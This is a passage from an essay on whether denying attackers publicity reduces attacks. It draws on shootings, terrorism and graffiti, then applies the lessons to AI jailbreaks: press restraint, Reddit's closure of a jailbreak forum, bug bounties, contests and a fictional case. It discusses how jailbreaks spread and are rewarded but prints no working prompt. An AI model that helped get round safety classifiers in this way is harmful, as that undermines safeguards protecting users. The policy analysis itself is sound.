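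Fox and colleagues measured coverage directly, using more than a dozen newspapers, several television programmes and the Associated Press. Public mass shootings led to a surge of stories, especially in the first three days, but the surges did not lead to more shootings in the short term. Limiting the study to public shootings made sense because the press covers them most, but it left a small sample, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

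Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, reached the opposite conclusion, that coverage leads to more shootings. Shootings cause coverage, so the two rise together whether or not coverage causes shootings. Jetter and Walker therefore looked for something that reduces coverage of shootings without affecting would-be shooters. They chose disasters in foreign countries where many Americans live, which take up time on the evening news that shootings would otherwise fill. According to an economics blog post of the same title (2022), they counted 490 segments about shootings on ABC's evening news from 2006 to 2017, and 158 disasters covering 950 days. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised the number of mass shootings by 73% of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted three to four weeks.

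That is a very large effect for one television programme, though its coverage is probably a proxy for news coverage in general. In an earlier version of *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, which used data from 2013 to mid-2016, the effect was shorter, lasting four to ten days.

Jetter and Walker also tried to distinguish fame-seeking from copying, which few others have done. Shooters who wanted fame would be expected to avoid the Olympics and the Super Bowl, when other news is certain to compete for coverage, but shootings were about as common on those days as on others. Shootings were more common after anniversaries of the deadliest past shootings. Jetter and Walker concluded that copying was the more likely mechanism.

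Neither test is strong. The Olympics, Super Bowls and Academy Awards took up about 125 of the 4,383 days, so by chance about 8 of the 265 days with a shooting should fall on them. If a quarter of all shooters were fame-seekers and all of them avoided these dates, the number would drop to about 6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An anniversary might also attract a fame-seeker, because reporters are bound to compare the two attacks.

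Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, examined whether an attacker's survival affects later attacks. Earlier research had found that the press covers surviving attackers more, and for longer. Using data on 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024, they estimated that each attack whose perpetrator lived led to 0.34 later attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene (uncertainty range 0.09 to 0.81), typically within about 20 days. Attacks in which the perpetrator died had a smaller effect, which fits the idea that longer coverage has more influence. But their method allowed only effects between 0 and 1, so it was bound to find some effect.

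Diouane and Silver also cite work on attackers who modeled themselves on a particular earlier killer. Nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after that killer did, and the average gap was about eight years. Nearly all studies of clustering would miss these people because they look only at the following days or weeks. A newspaper's restraint in the week of a shooting would also have little effect on an admirer who reads about it years later.

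### Leaving out the name

Lankford and Madfis propose that the press stop publishing the names and pictures of mass shooters, past or present, except when a suspect is on the run. The press could report everything else in as much detail as it likes. Two campaigns that inspired the proposal, Don't Name Them and No Notoriety, go further and also want coverage to shift from the killers to the victims. Lankford and Madfis think the public needs to know about killers' lives and motives so that families can recognise warning signs.

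Lankford and Madfis offer precedents to show that withholding publicity is practical. American television networks don't show fans who run onto the field during a game, and producers say they don't want to reward them. Many Finnish outlets refused to name the man who attacked a school in Kauhajoki in 2008. Canadian papers reported a 2016 school shooting in Saskatchewan almost minute by minute without naming the 17-year-old suspect, because Canadian law protects young suspects' identities. Lankford and Madfis don't present figures on whether fewer fans ran onto the field or fewer people attacked schools as a result.

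Proponents of withholding attackers' names accept that the names will leak onto blogs and forums, but argue that fame-seekers have delusions of grandeur and want the whole world to know them. That is plausible for the man they quote who admired killers whose faces appeared on every screen, but less so for members of online fandoms devoted to mass attackers, because those members already have the audience they care about.

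The proposal also conflicts with the Austrian guidelines, which asked journalists to leave out the method. Lankford and Madfis would let them report it in full. If Jetter and Walker are right that copying is the main mechanism, leaving out only the name would remove the least important part of the story.

The press has partly followed the campaigns' advice. Hrach's *News media heeding call to limit naming perpetrators in mass shootings* counted how often news reports named the attacker in the week after shootings between 1999 and 2021. Allowing for the number of deaths, naming began to decline in 2012, after relatives of people killed in a Colorado cinema asked the governor not to say the killer's name. But naming still varies between outlets and from one attack to the next. After a school shooting in Georgia in September 2024, Kappan, an education magazine, found more than 4,000 news items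 containing the names of the young attacker and his school.

Restraint by most newsrooms may not make much difference to what people read. The press review CJR, in *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting*, examined 6,337 English-language stories about the 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques. Only 14% of US publications and 30% of British ones named the killer. Yet 45% of the stories people shared most on Facebook named him, and one BBC story that did so drew almost 700,000 shares. Readers don't necessarily insist on the name, though. The most shared story, with almost 1.4 million shares, was a set of biographies of the victims.

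No published study seems to have measured whether No Notoriety has reduced shootings. Hrach says his research can't answer that question, and it would be hard to answer. The United States had about 29 mass killings a year in the data that Towers and colleagues used. If killings happen independently, a study would need about 50 years of data before the change and 50 after it to have a good chance of distinguishing a 10% fall from luck. A 30% fall would be detectable with about five years on each side, provided nothing else changed. Researchers at the University of Illinois found that the rate of mass killings held steady from 2006 to October 2016, although naming of perpetrators had been declining since 2012. A large early effect is therefore unlikely, but there could easily be a small one that no one has noticed.

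### Terrorism

The case for denying terrorists attention is backed by better data because there are far more attacks to study. Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, studied 61,132 days on which a country suffered an attack, across 201 countries from 1970 to 2012. He counted *New York Times* articles about each attack and further attacks in the same country over the following week. Natural disasters in the United States allowed the same kind of test as in the shooting study, since they crowd out foreign news but have no obvious effect on terrorists abroad. One extra article led to about 1.4 more attacks in the following week and about three more casualties. When coverage fell, attacks did not seem to be merely postponed.

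The average country in the data had five attacks in the week after an attack, so 1.4 more is an increase of 28%. *Blowing Things Up* (Jetter, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at 11 to 15%, about half as much, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A big American disaster might also bias the estimate by distracting the US government as well as the newspapers, and so changing what the government does abroad. The estimate concerns attacks that lose coverage when something bigger happens, which are probably minor ones, so it may not hold for an attack so large that every paper leads with it.

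In a separate study of American television, Jetter estimated that each minute of al-Qaeda coverage in a half-hour news programme caused roughly one more attack by the group in the following week, and nearly five casualties. He suggests that a group attacks again while reporters are already there and the public already knows the story.

Not every attacker seems to respond to publicity. *Press Freedom, Publicity, and the Cross-National Incidence of Transnational Terrorism* argues that foreign attackers depend on press attention, which they get by striking powerful states, but that domestic attackers do not. This is hard to reconcile with Jetter's result, since most attacks worldwide are domestic. Perhaps domestic groups don't rely on foreign coverage when choosing targets but still take advantage of it.

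These studies deal with less coverage overall, whereas Bruno Frey proposed in 1987 to keep the coverage but leave it unclear who was responsible. According to Friedland's 2008 critique, *Fighting Political Terrorism by Refusing Recognition*, Frey reasoned that terrorists want to draw attention to their cause, so if officials don't attribute an attack to any one group, terrorists gain less from it and should give up violence or change tactics. In the payoff model, which uses invented numbers, naming four possible culprits would cut each one's credit to a quarter. The attacker who doesn't enjoy attacking would then attack once instead of three times, and the one who does would attack three times instead of five.

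No government seems to have adopted the proposal, so its effect is unknown. A group can also defeat it by proving responsibility. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), for example, used code words in its telephone warnings so that newsrooms and police knew they were genuine. The other three groups on the list would get free credit for an attack they hadn't carried out. Most terrorist attacks also go unclaimed, so officials would usually have no claim to cast doubt on.

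Britain tried a legal restriction in October 1988, when Margaret Thatcher's government barred television and radio from broadcasting the voices of people who spoke for Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, and ten other republican and loyalist organisations. Thatcher had said in 1985 that democracies must starve terrorists of "the oxygen of publicity". Broadcasters could still show the speakers and report their words, so they hired actors to read the words over the pictures, sometimes closely matching the speaker's lip movements. The next government lifted the ban in September 1994, two weeks after the IRA declared a ceasefire.

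The ban reduced Sinn Féin's publicity. The Glasgow University Media Group counted 93 television appearances by the party in the year before the ban and 34 in the year after, partly because producers dropped interviews to avoid the extra work the ban created. But it had no visible effect on violence. The conflict killed between 75 and 105 people in each year from 1988 to 1993, with no clear downward trend, and political negotiations explain the ceasefire much better. However, the ban was a poor test of whether withholding publicity reduces violence, because it restricted Sinn Féin's explanations but not the publicity that rewarded attacks. Bombs still made the news, the IRA still got the credit for them, and newspapers could print whatever Sinn Féin said.

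### Painted trains

In the 1970s and early 1980s, graffiti writers covered New York's subway trains with their pseudonyms. Trains suited them well because passengers and other writers would see the names all over the city. The Transit Authority tried fences, guard dogs, arrests and chemical washes, but writers kept painting the trains.

In 1984 David Gunn, the new president of the New York City Transit Authority, began the Clean Car Program. Once workers had cleaned a subway car, the authority would not run it again with graffiti on it. If someone painted it overnight, it stayed in the yard until workers had cleaned it. The authority extended the rule line by line and withdrew the last painted car in May 1989. In a 1990 account, Maryalice Sloan-Howitt and George Kelling argued that the policy succeeded because graffiti writers wanted to see their names on running trains, and the policy prevented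 that.

This is the closest of these cases to pure denial of fame. Graffiti writers could still paint, and for a while the fun and the risk were the same, but painting no longer brought them fame. However, during those years the authority also bought new cars, overhauled old ones and put more police in the yards, which made painting harder.

The programme also displaced vandalism. Writers moved to walls, rooftops and freight trains, and vandals began scratching subway windows, which workers couldn't simply wash clean. Writers could also photograph a train before anyone cleaned it. *Subway Art*, a book of such photographs, came out the year the programme began, and magazines and later websites gave writers a lasting audience that transport officials didn't control. The policy solved the Transit Authority's problem, but nobody measured whether the city as a whole had less graffiti.

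### When denial has a chance

The cases suggest that withholding publicity works when only a few people control the channels, the attacker wants a mass audience, and the attacker can't earn the same credit elsewhere.

| Case | Few channels | Motive needs a mass audience | No rival scoreboard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna's newspapers | Yes | No, mostly copying | Yes | Fewer suicides |
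| New York's trains | Yes, one owner | Partly, other writers mattered too | No, walls and photographs | Clean trains, writers moved |
| Mass shooters' names | No | For some | No, online fandoms | Unmeasured |
| Sinn Féin's voices | Yes for broadcasting | Partly | No, newspapers carried on | No visible change in violence |
| Fans on the field | Yes, a few networks | Probably | Yes, until phones | Unmeasured |
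| Attrition.org's closing | Yes, a few archives | No, peers | No, other archives | Defacers reported elsewhere |

None of these cases both meets all three conditions and has a measured outcome. Vienna has the best figures, but its success doesn't depend on anybody wanting fame. Fans who run onto the field fit the conditions best, but researchers don't seem to have studied them. The conditions are therefore a reasonable inference from partial successes and failures.

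Attacks on AI systems mostly don't meet the condition about channels, because a jailbreak can spread online without a journalist being involved. One exception is a chatbot that posts in public, as Microsoft's Tay did. Its owner controls the display as completely as New York controlled its trains, and can switch it off. Another is an attack that leaves nothing to see, as with the outages at ChatGPT. The company can often deny the attackers credit by not confirming their role.

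Attackers differ in how much they want a mass audience. The intruder who wanted to embarrass Amazon was eager for one, but most people who publish jailbreaks seem content with an audience of other jailbreakers.

People seeking notoriety have many sources of recognition outside the press, such as upvotes and Discord replies, which don't depend on any editor. Newsrooms probably have more influence over the online fans of mass attackers, who get many of their facts from the press.

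The lesson about copying may apply to AI better than the lesson about fame. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on how media depictions shape violence, reports the criminologist Ray Surette's conclusion that copycat crime is more common where the media supply usable instructions, as in property crime, and rarer in violence that expresses a feeling. A published jailbreak is a usable instruction because readers can paste it into a chatbot. A news story that reports a jailbreak but leaves out the prompt would prevent some copying even if the person who wrote the prompt gets all the fame. How much depends on whether would-be copiers know where else to find the prompt and how soon the company blocks it.

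## Could publicity be withheld from attacks involving AI?

Reporters who leave a working prompt out of a story about a jailbreak can also leave out the jailbreaker's name. Security companies and websites control some of the attention attackers get too, because the companies name hacker groups and the websites choose which forums to host. But nobody controls what jailbreakers tell each other in private, and they get most of their credit from their peers.

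### Leaving out the name

Reporters have had the most practice with ransomware gangs, which lock up or steal a company's data and demand payment. *Press and pressure*, an investigation by the security company Sophos, describes gangs that run something like press offices. One of them, Vice Society, publicly thanked a journalist for an article that put it in a "top 5" of 2022, and told reporters it tried to answer questions within 24 hours. Another warned victims that it would send their data to the media if they didn't pay, so coverage helped it earn money as well as a reputation.

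Sophos asks journalists to talk to attackers only when that serves the public or helps defenders. It also asks them to publish what defenders need without glorifying anyone, to support colleagues whom attackers target, and to name or credit an attacker only when doing so is purely factual and in the public interest.

A reporter who followed these rules on a jailbreak story would name the company and the product, so that users could tell whether the weakness affected them. The story would say what kind of request got through, how often, and whether the company had fixed the problem. It would leave out the attacker's pseudonym and boast, along with the screenshot, which usually contains the joke and often serves as the attacker's signature.

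The OECD's AI incident monitor already has an entry that describes attacks without crediting an attacker. *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability* (2025) reports how easily people can jailbreak ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The warning came from researchers, so there was no attacker seeking notoriety to leave out. The entry's summary also omits failure rates, so readers can't tell which chatbot did worst. A report that withholds publicity from attackers needs to describe the weakness more precisely than this, or it only gives readers less information.

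Checking claims before repeating them may do more good than leaving out names, because false claims are so easy to make. The sites that reported a possible breach at OpenAI in February 2025 would have done better to wait for KELA's check. Asking the company for comment isn't enough. In Computer Weekly's *How ransomware gangs use the tech media against their victims*, Christopher Budd of Sophos warns that a company can no longer get away with saying it lost no data, because attackers now publish proof that it did. During the 2023 attacks on Las Vegas casinos, the attackers published a 1,300-word account, and Budd thought its technical detail was solid.

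A claimed jailbreak is easier to check than a claimed break-in. A reporter with an ordinary account can try the prompt 10 or 20 times on a forbidden but harmless request and count how often it works. This test doesn't show whether the alarming answers in a screenshot were accurate or which model wrote them. Anthropic disputed Pliny's claims about Fable 5 on the second point. The test also stops working once the company blocks the prompt. Finding an expert to check the answers takes a day or more, and by then other outlets will have published.

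Nobody has measured whether press restraint reduces attacks on AI systems. In other fields, there is better evidence that it prevents imitation than that it discourages fame-seekers. Restraint would mainly affect attackers who seek press coverage, such as Anonymous Sudan and the intruder who tampered with Amazon's coding assistant.

Some attackers would benefit if the press did not cover them. The developers of WormGPT, a chatbot they sold to criminals, closed the project and blamed reporters, complaining that "we are increasingly harmed by the media's portrayal". They may have had other, unstated reasons, but people who sell criminal tools want customers to hear about them and the police not to, and news coverage reaches both. Interviews with criminals can also make crime more or less appealing. Sophos found that most of these interviews made ransomware sound glamorous and lucrative, but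 in one a gang member talked about waking up in fear and hiding even from his wife.

### Less flattering names for hackers

In August 2024 Jen Easterly, who then ran the US cybersecurity agency CISA, complained at the Black Hat security conference that the industry glamorised its enemies. "We give them names that imply power and charisma," she said, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. She suggested "weak weasel" and "doofus dingo" instead. At the entrance to the exhibition hall, CrowdStrike was displaying a giant statue of Scattered Spider, the group behind attacks on two casino companies. CrowdStrike denied that its statues glamorised adversaries, saying they embodied the adversaries' ill intent and reminded people that a human was behind every attack.

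The security companies that track and name hackers would have to act on Easterly's advice. The names they choose reach the press, the public and presumably the hackers. If anything, the names have become more memorable in the two years since Easterly spoke. At that time, IBM and Google's security firm Mandiant still gave groups plain numbers. On 24 July 2026 Google announced in *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) that it was dropping the numbers, because it wanted threat tracking to rely on intuition rather than memorisation. The criminal group FIN7 became Wild Comet. Where a group has no earlier name, Google picks the first word at random to avoid bias, which also prevents deliberate flattery.

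In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike agreed to publish a table matching their names for the same groups. CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* describes this as an aid to translation, since both companies said they weren't forcing anyone onto a single system. One Russian group, Sandworm, has more than a dozen other labels by SecurityWeek's count, including Voodoo Bear and Seashell Blizzard.

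Easterly tried again that month with Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in Just Security's *Call Them What They Are*. They rejected the companies' claim that a single standard was impractical, pointing out that doctors share disease codes and NATO has standard names for aircraft. They thought the obstacle was marketing, because a name like Wicked Panda reminds people of the firm that invented it. They wanted governments to attribute attacks faster, under dull names, and to reward companies that used the same names. Google's change a year later went against this advice.

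Giving attackers ridiculous names also draws criticism. When Microsoft switched to weather-themed names for hacking groups in April 2023, experts complained that Strawberry Tempest and Pistachio Tempest sounded like ice cream or cocktails. A hospital shut down by a group called Doofus Dingo would probably object to that name too.

Duller names probably wouldn't reduce attacks much. Many of the groups are government spies, who would rather go unnoticed. The groups that want attention usually name themselves, as Anonymous Sudan did. Cloudflare calls that group LameDuck, the kind of unflattering name Easterly wanted, but reporters mostly used the name the group had chosen. Sophos mentions a ransomware gang that refused to adopt a name and became known as "NoName ransomware".

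The better argument for plain names is that hacking groups with catchy ones get credit for attacks they may not have carried out. When hackers disrupted the British retailer M&S in 2025, a *Times* headline blamed Scattered Spider and another group, although Easterly and Martin pointed out that nobody yet knew whether Scattered Spider was responsible. They also wanted reports to say "China" or "Russia" outright when the evidence was clear. This is nearly the opposite of Bruno Frey's proposal to leave responsibility for terrorist attacks vague. When a foreign government is behind an attack, the public's need to know outweighs any wish to deny the attacker credit, which a spy agency probably doesn't want anyway.

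### A random name for every bug

People who attack AI systems are more often individuals than groups, and the names go to their discoveries. Naming has been a problem with software flaws for longer. Each flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, such as CVE-2014-0160, but most people who have heard of that flaw know it as Heartbleed. Firms that find flaws like to give them dramatic names and sometimes logos.

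Names given to software bugs can cause alarm out of proportion to the danger. When CrowdStrike announced a bug called Venom in 2015, *Fortune* reported that it "shatters cloud security". According to *The Christian Science Monitor*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported one day that companies were scrambling and told readers the next that they might have missed it. Most experts had concluded that Venom would be hard to exploit.

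CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, offered an alternative in the autumn of 2020. Its Vulnonym project gave each new flaw a random adjective and noun. SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities* explains that the project used the Cantor depairing function, which turns any whole number into a unique pair of numbers, so no two flaws share a name. The number 8, for example, becomes 1 and 2, which could stand for the first word on a list of adjectives and the second on a list of nouns. A bot posted the names on Twitter, including Privileged Ukulele and Collected Camp.

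Random words don't stay neutral. Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* says the first name its writer saw in the feed was Terrible Meteor, which sounds apocalyptic. Another name, Filthy Python, had nothing to do with the programming language, though a programmer would naturally assume it did. CERT/CC had tried to remove frightening and offensive words beforehand and offered to replace any name that upset somebody.

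Vulnonym doesn't seem to have changed how researchers publicise their work. CERT/CC staff said they "fully expect researchers to keep naming vulnerabilities" and didn't mean to replace those names (quoted in Vumetric's *CERT/CC*, 2020). The bot was for the great majority of flaws, which nobody bothers to name. Researchers who wanted publicity could carry on as before. Hacktron, for example, gave its 2026 investigation a name and a website.

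Dropping dramatic names for security flaws might do little harm to safety. The software company Red Hat concluded in a retrospective on the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown that the names made the flaws easier to discuss but didn't get them fixed more effectively than numbers would have. Red Hat has some reason to dislike such names, since it presumably has to reassure customers whenever a bug becomes famous, but its engineers were in a good position to see what got fixed.

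An AI company or a bug-bounty firm could number jailbreaks in the same way, and reporters could add a dry label from the draft severity scale. This would influence what journalists and officials call a jailbreak, but other jailbreakers would keep using the name its author gave it, especially if the author had signed the prompt, as Pliny did.

### Closing the forum

A website can close the forum where jailbreakers praise each other, which a newspaper can't do. In December 2025 Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 members. Reddit's only stated reason was that the forum had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. Reddit probably had reasons other than denying jailbreakers attention. Some people guessed that the prompts could interfere with its deals to supply data to AI companies.

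At about the same time, X published new terms, effective from 15 January 2026, that forbid "jailbreaking" and prompt injection meant to override safety controls. Users who break them could lose their accounts. Pliny spotted the change and publicized it on X.

PiunikaWeb reported within hours of the Reddit ban that former members were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can close. One is a small forum that runs on Lemmy, free software for building Reddit-like sites. According to the website-checking service URLert, the forum claims to belong to the ChatGPTJailbreak community and ranks around 1.8 millionth among websites by popularity, so it can't have taken in more than a small part of the old membership. Nobody seems to have counted how many members went to Discord, joined other Reddit forums or just stopped.

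The change at X had even less visible effect. Five months after it took effect, Pliny posted the Fable 5 screenshots there, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that many jailbreakers were still publishing on X. X may not enforce the rule, or the rule may be meant for people who manipulate X's own services, such as its chatbot Grok, and not for people who post about other companies' chatbots.

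Reddit's earlier bans are better documented. In 2015 it closed FatPeopleHate, which mocked fat people, and the racist forum CoonTown. According to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that some users left and that those who stayed used much less hate speech. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums for hateful content, but left their members' accounts alone. In *Can hate speech be banned online?* (2026), Di Lizia and Shevchenko used more than 2 billion comments to compare about 189,000 of these members with all other Reddit users before and after the ban.

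Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted only comments outside the banned forums, because closing a hateful forum would otherwise lower the total even if nobody had changed, a problem they see in earlier research. Members didn't leave Reddit any faster than other users. Those who had spent most of their time in the banned forums wrote about 5% more comments elsewhere (the paper's introduction says 10%). The rise came entirely from members of left-wing forums, whose core users wrote about 15% more. Slurs in members' comments fell by about 20%, mainly because members of right-wing forums used fewer. Former members replied to one another more often in the first week, probably to discuss the ban, and then no more than before, so the researchers found no sign that the banned communities had rebuilt themselves on Reddit.

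The 20% figure has some weaknesses. It was about the same for people who had barely used the banned forums as for people who had used them heavily. Di Lizia and Shevchenko infer that whether people were exposed mattered more than how much. But if the ban changed people's behavior, heavy users should have changed most, so something else in the summer of 2020 may have affected this kind of user. A list of slurs also misses hatred expressed in coded language. And the data cover only Reddit, so a person who became politer there and worse somewhere else would count as a success.

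Some users moved to other sites after Reddit banned their forums. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examines four bans between 2015 and 2020 that sent users to Voat, a Reddit-like site. The ban of GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, in September 2018 coincided with Voat's biggest day for new accounts since 2015. But migrants lost most of their potential audience. In six general-interest forums that existed on both sites, Reddit had 158 times as much activity as Voat. Studies of The_Donald and Incels, two forums whose members moved to websites of their own, found that participation fell but some content became more extreme.

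Reddit has also tried a milder measure, quarantine, which leaves a forum open but makes it harder for outsiders to find by chance. Quarantine sharply reduced the number of newcomers but hardly changed the behavior of existing members. A jailbreak forum would probably respond similarly. Somebody who found a prompt by searching for "ChatGPT won't answer" may never find a Discord server, so a ban should reduce casual copying. Committed jailbreakers would lose less, because someone who wants to impress experts may find a better audience on Pliny's Discord server than among 229,000 subscribers who mostly read without posting.

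Reddit could remove every post about jailbreaks without preventing any, because jailbreaks, unlike hate speech, happen in the chatbot rather than on the forum. Counting posts is also a misleading way to measure the effect of removing them, because they were probably declining anyway. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, found that posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% of the total in March 2023 to 0.4%, even though the forum stayed open. Some of the discussion may have moved to r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and some people presumably got bored or found that the old tricks no longer worked.

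### What might go wrong

Trying to hide something can draw attention to it. The Reddit ban made news and gave Pliny and others a reason to talk about censorship. OpenAI's first explanation of the ChatGPT outages, which mentioned no attack, angered Anonymous Sudan. But these were visible acts that people could protest. If an editor left a jailbreaker's pseudonym out of the ninth paragraph of an article, the jailbreaker would notice but readers wouldn't. Even a visible ban seems to attract extra attention only briefly, if the one-week burst of replies in 2020 is typical.

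A more serious worry is that the public and regulators need to know when AI systems fail. Reports can give them most of what they need without naming the attacker, since a failure rate is equally useful whoever discovered it. But sometimes the attacker's identity matters. Readers of a story about Hacktron ought to learn that the firm sells security work, though such a firm is also among the attackers most dependent on press coverage. Pliny argues in public that companies should remove safeguards, and it would be odd to report the argument and conceal who was making it. Press restraint therefore best suits anonymous show-offs with no cause and nothing to sell, who probably already get the least coverage.

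Companies could also use the policy to suppress criticism by dismissing inconvenient researchers as attention-seekers. This would probably backfire. CERT/CC's guidance on reporting flaws warns that once a company's products attract critical attention, people are likely to find more flaws in them and less likely to report them privately first. It also says companies "should not underestimate spite as a motivation for vulnerability discovery". The main protection is that editors, not companies, would apply the rule, and they would withhold only the attacker's name, never the product's. A researcher who expects bad treatment can also publish alone, even anonymously, or ask a neutral coordinator to pass on the report, so that somebody outside the company knows what it was told and when.

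Closing forums, unlike press restraint, can move new jailbreak prompts out of researchers' view. *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a post on the opinion blog RoboRhythms, argues that the forum was a public stress test and that pushing people into private spaces hides weaknesses without fixing them. The post offers no data, and there isn't much evidence for its claim that the ban was a plot to protect companies' image. But Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector learned from public posts, and if the best new prompts appear only on closed servers, outside researchers will be training detectors on old ones.

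None of these measures would remove an attacker's reputation among peers, since a few dozen people on a private server can remember a ranking. Restraint by the press and platforms can only change who else hears about it.

### One jailbreak, reported twice

Suppose a user named Nightjar posts a jailbreak for Harbor, a fictional AI assistant with 50 million users. The post includes a screenshot of Harbor answering a question about poisonous gas, captioned "every safeguard is dead". In fact, the prompt works only on chemistry questions, in 4 out of 20 tries, and the answers contain only what is in university textbooks.

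With full publicity, a news site runs the screenshot and the boast two hours later, and 40 others copy the story. On Saturday, Harbor's maker disputes the claim, which leads to another round of stories. With restraint, reporters spend the weekend testing the prompt and finding a chemist to read the answers, and publish on Monday.

| Audience | Full publicity | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Other jailbreakers | The prompt, the joke and the author, on Friday | The same, on Friday |
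| General readers | Nightjar has "killed" Harbor's safeguards | Harbor's chemistry safeguard fails about one time in five, and the answers match a textbook |
| Would-be copiers | A name to search for, which leads to the prompt | A prompt exists somewhere |
| Officials | A frightening picture and a denial | A failure rate, an expert's opinion and a date for the fix |
| Harbor's maker | The prompt, and a public relations crisis | The prompt, and some specific questions from reporters |

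Restraint leaves general readers and officials better informed, but they get the information two and a half days later. If the answers had been dangerous, that delay could have mattered, and reporters would have had to warn officials or publish sooner. Readers also lose the author's name, which can help them judge a claim. If two of Nightjar's last three claims had turned out to be fake, anybody who remembered them would have had reason to be sceptical on seeing the name. A reporter who leaves it out could say instead that the author has exaggerated before.

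In the payoff model, the effect of newsroom restraint on Nightjar depends on how much of the attention comes from peers. Suppose again that a first attack brings 100 units of attention. If 60 come from peers and 40 from the public, perfect restraint by every newsroom leaves 60. If Nightjar cares mostly about headlines, with 10 from peers and 90 from the public, the same restraint leaves 10.

| Effort per attack | Attacks worth making with full publicity | With restraint, mostly wants peers | With restraint, mostly wants headlines |
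|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

If the press doesn't cover jailbreaks, people seeking headlines won't attempt ones that take real work, but they will still try easy ones for the approval of a few peers. Press restraint should therefore work better for products with strong safeguards, and least well for a small company's chatbot that anyone can trick in a minute.

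## Can recognition be redirected, or attackers discouraged in other ways?

Besides withholding publicity from attackers, a company can redirect recognition by offering the same people credit, money or status for finding weaknesses with permission. The largest AI companies now spend substantial sums on this. It will attract people who want to be noticed only if the permitted route lets others notice them, and for jailbreaks it often doesn't.

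### Well paid, but quiet

In 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000 for each new one. The top prize rose to $25,000 in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison of companies' schemes. The top prize is now $35,000.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the current procedure. People apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. Applicants whom Anthropic accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then get a list of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, which is guarded by the same classifiers as the public version. To win, a participant needs one technique that gets detailed answers across the list. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy against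 an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion.

Participants may tell people that they take part, for example on a CV. They may not name other participants or reveal a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, so a winner can't show anyone what they did.

OpenAI's equivalent programme pays more and is equally confidential. In July OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on biological jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

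The programmes that offer public credit mostly exclude jailbreaks. In its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic will name the finder of a flaw and supports the finder's right to publish once both agree on the timing, but it asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead. OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March, which pays up to $7,500, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. The bounty covers AI agents that take harmful actions, for instance, but excludes the jailbreaks that make the funniest screenshots, which merely make a model rude or produce information that any search engine would find.

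The largest rewards are for ordinary software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a five-tier loyalty scheme and short campaigns with extra money for testing newly launched features. The tiers give regular finders a kind of rank, and the campaigns pay people to test new features when the press is also interested. There is no comparable scheme for hobbyists who find a new jailbreak on launch day.

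Anthropic's open programme for hacking with Fable 5 comes closest to redirecting recognition, because it allows coordinated publication. When announcing it, however, Anthropic promised to review submissions but did not mention payment.

### Contests with a leaderboard

Contests are better than bounties at providing an audience. HackAPrompt, a public competition in making language models disobey their instructions, has drawn about 30,000 people. Its first round, in 2023, had about 2,800 entrants, who submitted more than 600,000 prompts. The organisers set ten levels and gave more points for harder levels and shorter prompts. Entrants could see their rank on a public leaderboard, and the forbidden output was a harmless phrase. The contest therefore rewarded the same skill as jailbreaking, in front of the same sort of peers, without requiring anyone to produce anything dangerous.

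In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels of forbidden questions about chemical weapons. By its own count, 339 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model over about a week. Four got through all the levels and shared $55,000. This seems to be the contest that Pliny sat out. If so, even an open contest with cash prizes did not win over the best-known person it might have attracted. Publishing the data, as Pliny demanded, would have cost Anthropic little money but might have helped people copy the attacks.

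Contests also offer recognition for only a few weeks, but new models come out all year, so a jailbreaker who enjoyed the attention of being on a leaderboard has a reason to post their next jailbreak on X.

### Who would switch?

Suppose a jailbreaker puts a dollar value on the pleasure of posting immediately and weighs that against the chance of winning Anthropic's $35,000. Apart from the $35,000, the numbers in this table are invented.

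| What the jailbreaker has | Value of posting now | Chance of the bounty | Expected bounty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rude or funny answer | $500 | 0 | $0 | Post |
| A jailbreak for one kind of request | $500 | 1% | $350 | Post |
| A universal jailbreak, and a place in the programme | $5,000 | 40% | $14,000 | Report |
| A universal jailbreak, but a rejected application | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | Post |

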